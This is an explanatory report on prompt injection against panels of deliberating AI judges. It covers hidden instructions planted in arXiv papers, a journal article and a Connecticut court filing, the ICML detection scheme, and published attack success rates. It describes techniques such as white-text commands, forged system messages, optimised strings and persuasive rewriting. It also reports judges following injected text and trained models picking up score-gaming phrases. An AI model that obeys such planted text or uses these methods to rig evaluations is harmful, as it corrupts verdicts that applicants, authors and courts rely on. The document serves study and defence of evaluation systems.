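# Prompt injection that spreads through a panel of deliberating AI judges

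## What a panel of AI judges is and how injected text reaches it

A panel of AI judges is a group of language models that assess the same piece of writing, together with a rule or another model that combines their opinions into one verdict. Such panels now grade answers, review papers and screen content. Some panels vote without conferring, while in others the judges deliberate, reading one another's opinions and possibly changing their own before the verdict. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in the material under review to control the model that reads it. On a deliberating panel, a judge that obeys this text may also sway the others, because they read its opinion. Researchers have mostly studied how injected text controls a single judge separately from how an opinion spreads through a group.

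### One stream of text

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference version, which helps little when a good answer can take many forms. A language model can follow a rubric written in ordinary English and apply it to any number of texts at machine speed. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as a function:

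$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the thing under evaluation, *C* is the context (the rubric, perhaps with a reference answer or worked examples) and *ŷ* is the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by whether they score one text, compare two or rank more than two. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards in training, so a judge's error can do harm well beyond a single evaluation.

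Although the formula keeps *x* and *C* apart, developers usually paste the rubric and the text under review into one long prompt, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, traces the whole problem to this habit of "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, inserts the agent's answer word for word into its judge's prompt without even a separator between answer and rubric, and a single call to the judge decides the result for the whole test item.

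Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. The fix was the parameterised query, which sets in advance which part of a request is code and which is data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same fix does not work for prompts because the database language SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language does not. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a model has no inner category of "instruction" and only predicts the next token. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model as a judge to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Google's security engineers concede, in a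 passage reprinted by Willison, that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt.

Model makers put markers around each segment of text to identify it as coming from the operator, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models internally represent text according to these labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifiers gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct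 markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text, so how the text sounded mattered more than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. None of these trials involved a judge, but the result could plausibly carry over. If a sentence in a grant proposal sounds like the funder's instructions, a judge may treat it as coming from the funder, whatever marker surrounds it.

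If models are vulnerable to injection because they read everything in a single stream, splitting that stream should help. For *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), researchers trained two versions of each of two small Qwen models, one with the system prompt, user input and reply in separate streams and one with the same data in a single stream. Attacks succeeded less often against the multi-stream versions on nearly every injection benchmark, even without any security training. However, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one representation with no enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how close to zero a good defence can bring the attack success rate.

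### What counts as prompt injection

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who slips malicious instructions into the conversation. For an AI judge, that third party is whoever wrote the material being judged. A grant applicant, for example, only submits a document and never touches the funder's system, which is why security people call this form of the attack "indirect". Hidden instructions like these have already appeared in real papers and court filings.

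In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the person using a model tricks it into breaking its maker's rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection, because they don't see a vendor's embarrassment as their problem. The distinction is not quite settled, since Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection when the user's message impersonates a higher-ranking role. The dispute matters little for panels, because the funder who runs the judges doesn't want to deceive them.

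Misleading content is harder to distinguish from injection. An applicant may sincerely overrate a project, and a judge that believes the applicant has made an ordinary mistake about the work. Injected text instead targets the judge's task, by dictating a score or rewriting the criteria. Fabrication is an intermediate case. In the experiments of *Gaming the Judge* (2026), invented reports of progress in an agent's written reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V wrongly passed failed work by 20 to 30 percentage points. Such reports are dishonest, but they still make claims that the judge could check. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes detecting them as hard as detecting a lie.

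*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can respond to an injected instruction: executing it, ignoring it, or processing it as part of the data. A simple pass-or-fail test doesn't separate these. A judge should process the instruction as data, because it is evidence that somebody tried to rig the review. Ignoring it may be good enough when summarising a web page, but a judge that does so discards a relevant fact about the proposal.

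### Who reads what

Suppose a foundation asks three models, A, B and C, to score a grant proposal. The proposal is weak, but its file contains a sentence, invisible on the page, that tells any AI reviewer to recommend funding. All three models read the sentence. A follows it and recommends funding, while B and C ignore it and recommend rejection. The outcome then depends on how the foundation has set up the panel.

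Under plain voting, each judge receives the rubric and the raw proposal and returns a verdict without reading what the other judges wrote. A fixed rule then combines the verdicts. If injected text has captured only judge A, A loses two to one under a majority rule, but its high mark still raises the result if the rule is an average. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used this type of panel. Five models from five vendors independently re-judged every apparent success of an attack, and the team kept each judge's raw verdict so that anyone could apply a different rule later. An earlier version of the panel had three judges, one of which confirmed 99–100% of its cases, so in effect a majority needed only one more vote to confirm. A captured judge on a three-member panel likewise leaves the attacker needing only one more vote for a majority.

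*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early panel of AI judges that debate, built to compare chatbots' answers. Every judge gets its own persona and the same prompt template, which contains the material to be judged and a slot for the chat history. The debate takes place by adding the judges' messages to that slot. In the one-by-one version, the judges speak in a set order, and the software pastes what earlier speakers said into the next speaker's slot. In the simultaneous version, all the judges write at once in each round, so speaking order has no effect. A third version adds a separate model that summarises each round and gives every judge the summary. The judges are not asked to agree, and at the end the software takes a majority vote, or an average if the task calls for scores.

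Every ChatEval judge reads both the raw material and the other judges' messages in its prompt. In the foundation's case, B's prompt would contain the rubric, the proposal with its hidden sentence, and a message from A. If A speaks first in the one-by-one version, B and C read A's opinion before forming their own, whereas in the simultaneous version they form a first opinion alone. Chan and colleagues found the one-by-one version the most accurate, at 60% agreement with human annotators against 55% for the other two versions and 53.8% for a single judge, all using ChatGPT. The test had 80 questions, so the best debate agreed with the annotators on five more questions than the single judge did. When the judges had identical personas, debate did no better than a single judge.

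In other designs, one judge makes the final decision. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes CourtEval, in which a grader scores the text, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers the critic, and the grader then revises the score, having seen both the raw text and the arguments. In MAJ-EVAL, also in Yu's review, groups of judges debate among themselves before an aggregator combines their feedback, and an aggregator need not see the raw text. If the foundation used a final judge that read only the opinions of A, B and C, that judge would never see the hidden sentence in the proposal, but everything it knew about the proposal would come through those three, and A's account is corrupt. You and colleagues use the term "upstream lock-in" for the general problem, in which a flaw in an early stage constrains every later judgment.

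### Three routes to a wrong verdict

The attacker can win even if the judges never confer. If the hidden sentence had captured B as well as A, the proposal would have passed on a plain vote. This route is common exposure, in which the judges read the same injected text and enough of them follow it. Judges built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so an injection that captures one is more likely to capture another.

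Deliberation opens two more routes. The first is copying: A's message to the panel may repeat the injected instruction by quoting it, paraphrasing it or presenting it as part of the rubric. B and C did not follow the instruction when it appeared in an applicant's document, but they may be more likely to follow it when it appears in A's message. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits earlier work on "prompt infection" with demonstrating that instructions can spread between models this way.

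The other is persuasion. A writes that the method is sound and the team is strong, and recommends funding, without mentioning any instruction. B reads what looks like an ordinary opinion and changes its mind. Unlike A, which was captured by the injected text, B was persuaded by an argument, though that argument would not exist without the injected text. The two can mix in practice. *Mind Viruses* (2026) records an agent that passed on a planted idea while supplying its own reasons for doing so. It also records many cases in which the receiving agent talked the infected one out of the idea. Judges are allowed to talk in the hope that B and C might do the same for A.

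A defence that blocks one of these routes can leave another open. Against common exposure, the foundation has to control how the proposal reaches the judges, by marking it as quoted text, filtering it, or keeping the raw text from some of them. Forbidding discussion doesn't help, because the injected text doesn't need to pass between judges. Against copying, the foundation can treat the judges' messages as no more trustworthy than the proposal, and a filter that recognises instructions can work because the copied text contains one. It can also let judges exchange only scores, which can't carry an instruction, although a judge may still follow a colleague's score.

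Such a filter can't detect persuasion, because A's message is exactly the kind that a deliberating panel exists to exchange. The foundation could record every vote before discussion starts, protect dissenters, or send B and C back to the proposal to check A's claims. But if the panel shields some judges from the raw text, sending them back to check will expose them to the hidden sentence too.

### Three measures

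The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Studies define that result differently. *INFUSE* (2026) counts a success only if the injection influences what the agent does or decides, so quoting the planted text but declining to follow it doesn't count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) is stricter in 32 of its 41 scenarios, where the agent must both carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its final reply. On a panel of judges, success also depends on whether the target is one judge or the panel's decision. The foundation's attacker has succeeded against A but, under a majority rule, fails against the panel if B and C are not swayed. A success rate for single judges therefore can't be used as the rate for a panel.

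Exposure is the number or share of judges who read the injected text. In the example, it is three out of three, though only one judge was swayed. If the software had dropped the invisible sentence while preparing C's copy, exposure would be two, and C's correct verdict would not be evidence of resistance. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a separate label, "absent", for runs in which the injected text never reached the agent. A comparison between a panel that talks and one that only votes also needs the same number of judges to read the text in each panel.

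The adoption rate is the probability that a judge who disagreed with a given colleague holds that colleague's answer in the next round. Suppose B and C both disagree with A. If C switches to A's verdict after the first round and B doesn't, A's verdict has been adopted in one of two possible cases. A may also adopt the answer of B and C, so whether discussion helps the attacker depends on which switch is more common. It also depends on the model and the wording of its prompt. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated a jury and found that adding one line asking jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly raised the average number of vote changes per run from 2.0 to 6.0 for Llama-4-Scout, while GPT-4o stayed at 1.0. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs, and they don't show whose answer the jurors switched to.

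## Injected text found in real papers and court filings

In the summer of 2025, reporters at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The papers' lead authors were at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea, according to the text of the Nikkei article in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5475* (2025). The instructions asked for a good review, and some also told the tool not to mention weaknesses. The authors had typed them in white on a white page, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. A person sees blank space, but software that extracts the text from the file gives the model the hidden instructions along with everything else.

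A commentary by Zhicheng Lin, cited in *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) on the trade news site Tomorrow's Publisher, put the number of preprints with hidden prompts at 18. Searches that July of four other preprint servers, including SSRN, found none, and neither did a search of published papers. By November 2026, hidden prompts had turned up both on those other servers and in published papers.

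### A published paper and a preprint

The published paper appeared in October 2026 in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Its five authors worked at Northeast Forestry University in China. The article contained text telling an AI reviewer to drop its earlier instructions, praise the paper and mention nothing negative (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, noticed the text and warned about it on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation. On 19 November, Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

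The authors admitted putting the prompt into a revised version of the manuscript, in white one-point type inside the data-availability statement, according to Tomorrow's Publisher, citing the research-integrity site Retraction Watch. Their admission doesn't show whether the prompt worked, which depends on whether a referee gave the revised manuscript to a model and what the referee would have written without a model. The journal accepted the paper, but it might have done so anyway. Arsel suspects that automated copyediting also failed, since the instructions survived into the published article.

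Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a hidden prompt in a preprint on SSRN. He searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases, opened the file, searched it for the word "Ignore" and zoomed in on a tiny text box inside a figure, where the type was the same colour as the graph. The prompt was subtler than most because it asked for a balanced review that ended up favourable.

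The journal's version of that paper has no such text box. Either someone removed it before publication or the journal never received it, and either way a search of published papers would have missed it. Searching for stock phrases also misses injections that don't use them, such as a hidden note that reads like routine guidance to referees and never includes the word "Ignore". The known cases are therefore probably clumsier than average. They can't be used to estimate the share of all submissions that contain an injection, because a keyword search counts only the prompts that match.

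### A bribe or a trap

The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* reports that KAIST called the practice unacceptable, and that a KAIST associate professor who co-authored an affected paper agreed and planned to withdraw it. Other academics defended the prompts. A guest essay in The Scholarly Kitchen, *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), sets out the argument for them, which is that the hidden text is a sting operation that discourages referees who don't read the paper and does no harm to those who do.

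The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence in a statement it added to its *Publication Ethics* in July 2025. The conference had forbidden its referees to write reviews with language models, so in theory injected text would deceive nobody. ICML compared the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a referee money is guilty of misconduct even though referees aren't supposed to take it.

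The sting argument also has a practical flaw. A trap has to leave a mark that an editor can recognise, but a prompt that asks for praise produces a favourable review that looks like any other. The prompt therefore benefits the author without catching anyone. Lin similarly argues in the commentary that prompts asking only for positive judgements look more like attempts to influence the result.

ICML first investigated hidden prompts after it had decided which papers to accept. It found a handful in accepted papers but did not withdraw the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. Instead, it reported the cases to its oversight committee and board. ICML's statement does not give the number of rejected submissions with hidden prompts, so nobody can compare acceptance rates for papers with and without them. Even that comparison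 would be crude, since authors who cheat may differ from the rest in other ways.

The penalty became much harsher the following year. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, sets out rules under which prompt injection can lead to the rejection of every submission by anyone listed as an author on the offending paper, including co-authors who knew nothing about it. Philosophy News quotes an unnamed author who added a hidden prompt without consulting the co-authors and lost the submission at a major conference because of it. The account is hard to check, but if it is accurate, at least one conference was already screening files before review. New guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

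### Hidden prompts planted by the organisers

ICML's statement allows hidden prompts only if their purpose is to detect referees who use language models. In 2026 the conference put such a prompt in every submission. Referees worked under one of two policies described in ICML's *LLM Policy*. The stricter policy prohibits language models at any stage of reviewing, while the more permissive one lets referees use them to understand a paper and polish the review. No referee who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

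*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers detected reviews produced with a language model. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model that read the file. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the referee had only mentioned finding the hidden text. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

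ICML used hidden instructions in the PDFs to catch 795 reviews written with a model by 506 referees who had agreed not to use one. It deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated referees were among the 506. Each paper's authors had nominated a referee in exchange for having their own work reviewed. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by referees allowed to use models, so the rate among those who had agreed not to was higher. The true rate is higher still, because the method catches a referee who uploads the PDF and pastes in the answer, but misses one who rewrites the answer or removes the hidden instruction.

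This case shows more clearly than the others that text hidden in a submission can end up in a real review. An author's injection would get there the same way, when a referee gives the PDF to a chatbot and submits the output under their own name. Under the permissive policy, the injection can even reach a model without the referee breaking any rules, since a model that explains a paper to a referee also reads the hidden text.

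The organisers' request was much milder than a dishonest author's would be, though. It added two phrases and left the verdict alone. Shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. In contrast, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, found that most frontier models largely resisted simple injections seeking a better grade. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model could plausibly accept an odd request about wording and still refuse to change a score. Similarly, a referee might overlook a strange phrase but notice a glowing review of a bad paper.

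NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, copied the method in 2026, but careful reviewers could mistake its hidden prompts for the authors' own. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found a prompt when he converted a PDF into a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted it and rejected their paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading other referees' posts about them online. Auer worries that other referees have made the same mistake without correcting it. The organisers say they have told referees who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers.

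An AI judge could also make Auer's mistake, because hidden instructions don't show who planted them. On a deliberating panel, a judge that spots the text but wrongly blames the author could persuade the other judges to reject a sound paper. A rival with access to the file could exploit this by planting a crude injection for a judge to find.

### Courts

In the clearest court case, a man without a lawyer was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion with instructions hidden in tiny white type. They told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing the chief clerk's refusal to grant a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond. According to the court order, reproduced in Techdirt's *Prompt injection stories*, the text appeared under the heading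 and again at the end, apparently so that a model would read it several times.

*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed more white space than in the plaintiff's other filings and looked closer. No software detected the hidden text. The plaintiff had repeated his instructions at length, which left a visible gap that a single hidden sentence might not have left.

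The court ordered him to explain why it should not sanction him, and he hid more text in his reply. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video. He told the judge, Walter Spader Jr., that the original instructions were an audit, because he suspected that nobody was reading his filings and wanted to find out whether the court was using AI. He said the later messages were a joke.

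The audit defence fails for the same reason as the similar sting argument. An auditor checking whether a model was reading the filings could have instructed it to include a harmless telltale phrase, as ICML did. The injected text was instead an instruction to take the plaintiff's side. If it had worked, he would have won a favourable ruling, but a human judge could have given the same ruling, so he would have learned nothing about the court's software.

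Spader issued a 14-page sanctions decision even though his court does not use AI to process documents and so had no model for the injection to influence. He objected to the secrecy, reasoning that anything meant to influence a decision has to be said openly so the other side can answer. He compared the hidden text to a party arranging for an automated agent to contact a juror covertly during a trial. By this reasoning, the attempt itself is wrong, much as in ICML's comparison with bribery, and a court need not prove that any ruling changed.

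Techdirt mentions an earlier case from 2026 in which a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for the same trick. It also quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who had warned a year before about tools that summarise legal briefs. Such a tool processes a document's full text layer, including text humans can't see, so hidden instructions could slant the summary. The judge would then be like a panel's final judge who reads only the other judges' opinions. When lawyers tested this, only some models flagged the hidden instructions.

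### Where models already judge

According to *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), AAAI, a large AI conference, and Agents4Science, a conference run from Stanford, are formally adopting AI reviewers. Techdirt reports that courts are increasingly adopting summarising tools, whose summaries inform verdicts but don't decide them. Much of the remaining AI use comes from referees who paste manuscripts into chatbots despite the rules.

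None of the reports on these cases describes AI judges that read one another's opinions. The likely target was a single model, such as a referee's chatbot or a court's summariser. But a journal sends the same file to all of a paper's referees. If three referees each consult a chatbot, all three models read the injected text (common exposure), and an editor who sees three favourable reviews may take them for independent opinions. The editor usually doesn't know how many referees used a chatbot.

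*LLMs: You Can't Please Them All*, a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle, did target several judges at once. Entrants wrote essays meant to make AI judges disagree with each other. A grant applicant or an author instead wants enough favourable verdicts to win. Splitting the judges may not be enough for that in a plain vote, but on a deliberating panel, a judge who favours the attacker's submission can argue for it to the others.

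## How often injected text changes the verdict of a single judge

Injected text must capture a judge before that judge can argue for the attacker's submission. Reported success rates for this first step range from 0% to 99%. Some of this variation reflects differences between judges and between attacks, but much of it comes from how each team defined success.

### Commands, imitations, strings and rewrites

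The crudest attack is a direct command, like the hidden sentence in the foundation's grant proposal.

Other attacks imitate the evaluation itself. The attacker adds a line that looks like a system message, a note saying that somebody has already checked the answer, or the first words of the judge's own reasoning. Al Masoud and colleagues describe judges that wrongly accepted, in up to 80–90% of cases, answers consisting of just a punctuation mark or a stock opening to a chain of reasoning. Such text can also appear without a human attacker, because training a model on a judge's verdicts reinforces whatever earns better verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model's answers came to include phrases announcing the end of the text, restatements of the user's request that suited the model's answer, and repeated praise for that answer.

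An attacker can also use a search program to write the injected text. If the program has the judge's weights, it can calculate which changes to the text push the judge towards the verdict the attacker wants. Without the weights, it can try many variants and keep those that score best. The resulting text may be gibberish to a person.

Persuasive rewriting uses ordinary prose tuned to what the judge scores highly, with no commands or forged notes. It isn't strictly injected text, because the rewritten passage is also part of the material to be judged. But it can produce the same wrong verdict, and a filter that looks for instructions won't detect it.

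### The results of 2024 and 2025

The highest rates come from optimised strings. JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, used gradients to build a string that makes a judge pick the attacker's answer from a set of candidates. It succeeded in 89–99% of attempts, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, mainly against open models whose weights the attacker could use. In the same year, Raina, Liusie and Gales used a small model to find a phrase of as few as four words. Larger judges, including GPT-3.5, gave top marks to almost any text that ended with it. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored one, because the same phrase has to win whether the attacker's text comes first or second.

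Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four attacks on five judges, using 50 items from each of four tasks. Their strongest attack, which evolved its wording with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small open model Gemma-3-4B, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus. Even a bare command had success rates from 29.8% against Claude 3 Opus to 66.7% against Gemma-3-4B. Preference judgments were easier to manipulate than code reviews.

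The 73.8% success rate overstates how often the attack changes a verdict, because Maloyan and Namiot also counted a success when the score moved by at least two points. When they counted only changed verdicts, the same attack succeeded 35.6% of the time against Gemma-3-4B and 24.1% against Claude 3 Opus. The headline rates also appear to combine attackers who can only submit content with attackers who have tampered with the judge's instructions. Attacks through submitted content, the only kind open to a grant applicant, had average success rates of 35.7–53.2% depending on the method, compared with 47.2–68.5% for attackers who had tampered with the instructions.

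A judge's resistance also depends on how the developer words its task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a test system called RobustJudge that attaches attacks to deliberately poor answers. In one experiment, the judge chose between a good reference translation and a poor one with an attack that imitated a finished evaluation. Mistral-7B, a small open model, failed to prefer the good translation 37.5% of the time with a plain prompt template and 96.25% with the widely used Arena-Hard template. Llama-3.1-8B failed 6.67% of the time with the plain template, 0% with Arena-Hard and 73.33% with a template from Google. Al Masoud and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, put the template's effect at up to 40 percentage points, but both models' failure rates varied by more than that here.

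A developer can't just look up the safest template, because Arena-Hard protected Llama but left Mistral exposed. RobustJudge built a better template by swapping components in and out, using one judge, one attack and Chinese-to-English translation. On other language pairs, the new template cut Mistral's failures under the same attack to 14.17%, but Mistral still failed 38.33% of the time under a combination of several attacks. If the foundation rewords its rubric, it may have to retest its judges.

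### Frontier judges in 2026

By 2026 the strongest judges had become much harder to sway with a simple note. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of answers with a known winner and appended text to the losing answer. One version of this text was a note telling the evaluator that the answer had passed a check and deserved the higher rating. The judges had been told to ignore any claims about grading inside the answers. The note reversed 2.3% of previously correct verdicts each for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

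Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. If Haiku had followed its instruction to ignore the note, its accuracy should have stayed the same. Subramanian suggests that the frontier judges treat injected text as evidence against the answer that contains it.

This is encouraging, but the note was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a note would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether Haiku would also reject a good answer because a rival had attached a note to it.

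The notes were also fixed in advance and not revised in response to the judges. In Maloyan and Namiot's older experiments, by contrast, a search raised the success rate against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus by about 13 points over a bare command. The low rates of 2026 therefore apply to an attacker who makes one obvious attempt and does not refine it.

Smaller judges did far worse. The same note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, and a forged system message reversed 42.8%. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text and cost much less to run. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary items from one of the benchmarks. Larger decision models weren't reliably more resistant.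 Among three versions of Kev, the rate rose from 23% for the smallest to 36% for the largest.

A foundation therefore can't infer a judge's resistance from its accuracy, or assume that a judge that resists commands will resist everything else. In another of Subramanian's tests, adding fake citations to the losing answer changed roughly 30% of the verdicts of every generative judge, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most of their verdicts, even for the judges that almost never obeyed a planted note. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, which were also among the judges, compared every rewrite with its original, and both found the substance intact in at least 83% of cases.

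### AI paper reviewers

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how hidden prompts affect AI reviews of 1,136 papers from a machine-learning conference and an open science publisher. The researchers inserted one of 12 prompts at the beginning or end of each paper and compared the resulting review with a review of the clean version. The overall score rose by at least one point out of ten in 46–80% of cases, depending on the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate.

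Zhao and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. The model with the lowest manipulation rate, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, produced a readable review only about 62% of the time, so in many cases where it appeared to resist, it had just failed to review the paper. Subramanian found the opposite pattern, in which the best generative judges were almost immune. Wanjura and colleagues likewise found that most frontier models resisted simple attempts to raise a grade.

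Several differences could explain the conflict. Sonnet 4.5 is older than Subramanian's judges, which also had a warning to ignore claims about grading. A one-point rise is easier to produce than a reversed choice between two answers. A model's scores also vary from run to run, so some of the rises in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may have been due to chance. The evidence suggests that judges have improved since Sonnet 4.5, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much.

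The injected text changed reviews mainly by reducing criticism. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.62 fewer negative points and 1.13 more positive points per review, while GPT-4o made 1.37 fewer negative points and hardly any more positive ones. This could make a compromised judge hard to catch on a deliberating panel, because the other judges can check a false claim against the paper but not an objection that was never raised.

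Images can carry an attack too. Zhao and colleagues altered the pixels of figures too slightly for a person to notice, and the total scores that small open models gave across eight criteria rose by 9 to 14 points out of 80. The attack required access to the models' weights, and the researchers present it more as a stress test than as a realistic attack on a closed reviewer.

### Higher scores without an instruction

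An author may be able to sway an AI reviewer without hiding any text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four new versions of the abstract. An AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each version, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

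The team tried three ways of rewriting: keeping the meaning exactly, writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. They tested these methods on 80 rejected conference papers, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers, and compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the altered one. Fresh abstracts worked best overall, but about 38% of papers received a significantly higher rating when the team counted the most effective method for each paper. These papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

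The study also reports a rate above 60%, which counts any rise in the average rating. That rate is weak evidence of an effect, because a second batch of reviews of an unchanged paper would often average higher by chance. The 38% rate is stronger evidence, because with three methods per paper and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could account for at most 15%.

The success rate exceeded 50% among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, compared with less than 30% among borderline papers. Part of this gap may be regression to the mean, since a paper whose first ratings were low by chance tends to do better the next time. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although only the presentation had changed. The method did worse on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding on four with Gemini and one with GPT. Those papers were longer,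 so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

Two other projects support this. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that paraphrasing abstracts raised scores across several conferences and models, though its automatic check may miss small changes in what an abstract claims. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed more than the abstract. They enhanced the list of contributions, repositioned the related work and expanded the discussion, but kept the experiments and results the same. The project page reports an average gain of 1.21 points out of ten and a success rate of 75.1%, where success is a gain of at least one point. However, a longer discussion may improve a paper, so some human referees might also have raised their scores.

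Of these methods, only exaggerating the abstract is clearly dishonest. An author who has a model polish an abstract could get the same benefit without trying to cheat, if the model shares the reviewer's tastes.

### What each study counts as a success

The rates above can't go on a single scale, because each team asked a different question of its judges.

| Study | What counts as a success | Rate |
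|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | The score moves by two points or the verdict changes | 25.3–73.8% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, scoring one answer | The score rises at all, after an adjustment for changes in the answer's quality | 94.55% for the strongest attack |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, comparing two answers | The judge fails to prefer the better answer | 51.06% for the same attack |
| Subramanian | A correct choice becomes wrong when the note is present | 0–77.3% |
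| Zhao and colleagues | The overall score rises by at least one point out of ten | 46–80% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | The average of eight ratings rises significantly | About 38% |

The two rows for RobustJudge cover the same attack, four judges and translation task, but the rate was 94.55% under one definition and 51.06% under the other. Even the lower figure includes mistakes that the judge would have made without an attack, so it doesn't measure capture alone. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would fail exactly half the time without reading any injected text.

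Counting every rise as a success also hides how small some rises are. In RobustJudge, seven attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time on average, but they raised its scores by an average of only about 1.2 points out of ten. Under a majority vote, a rise that small can affect the outcome only if it changes the judge's vote from rejection to approval.

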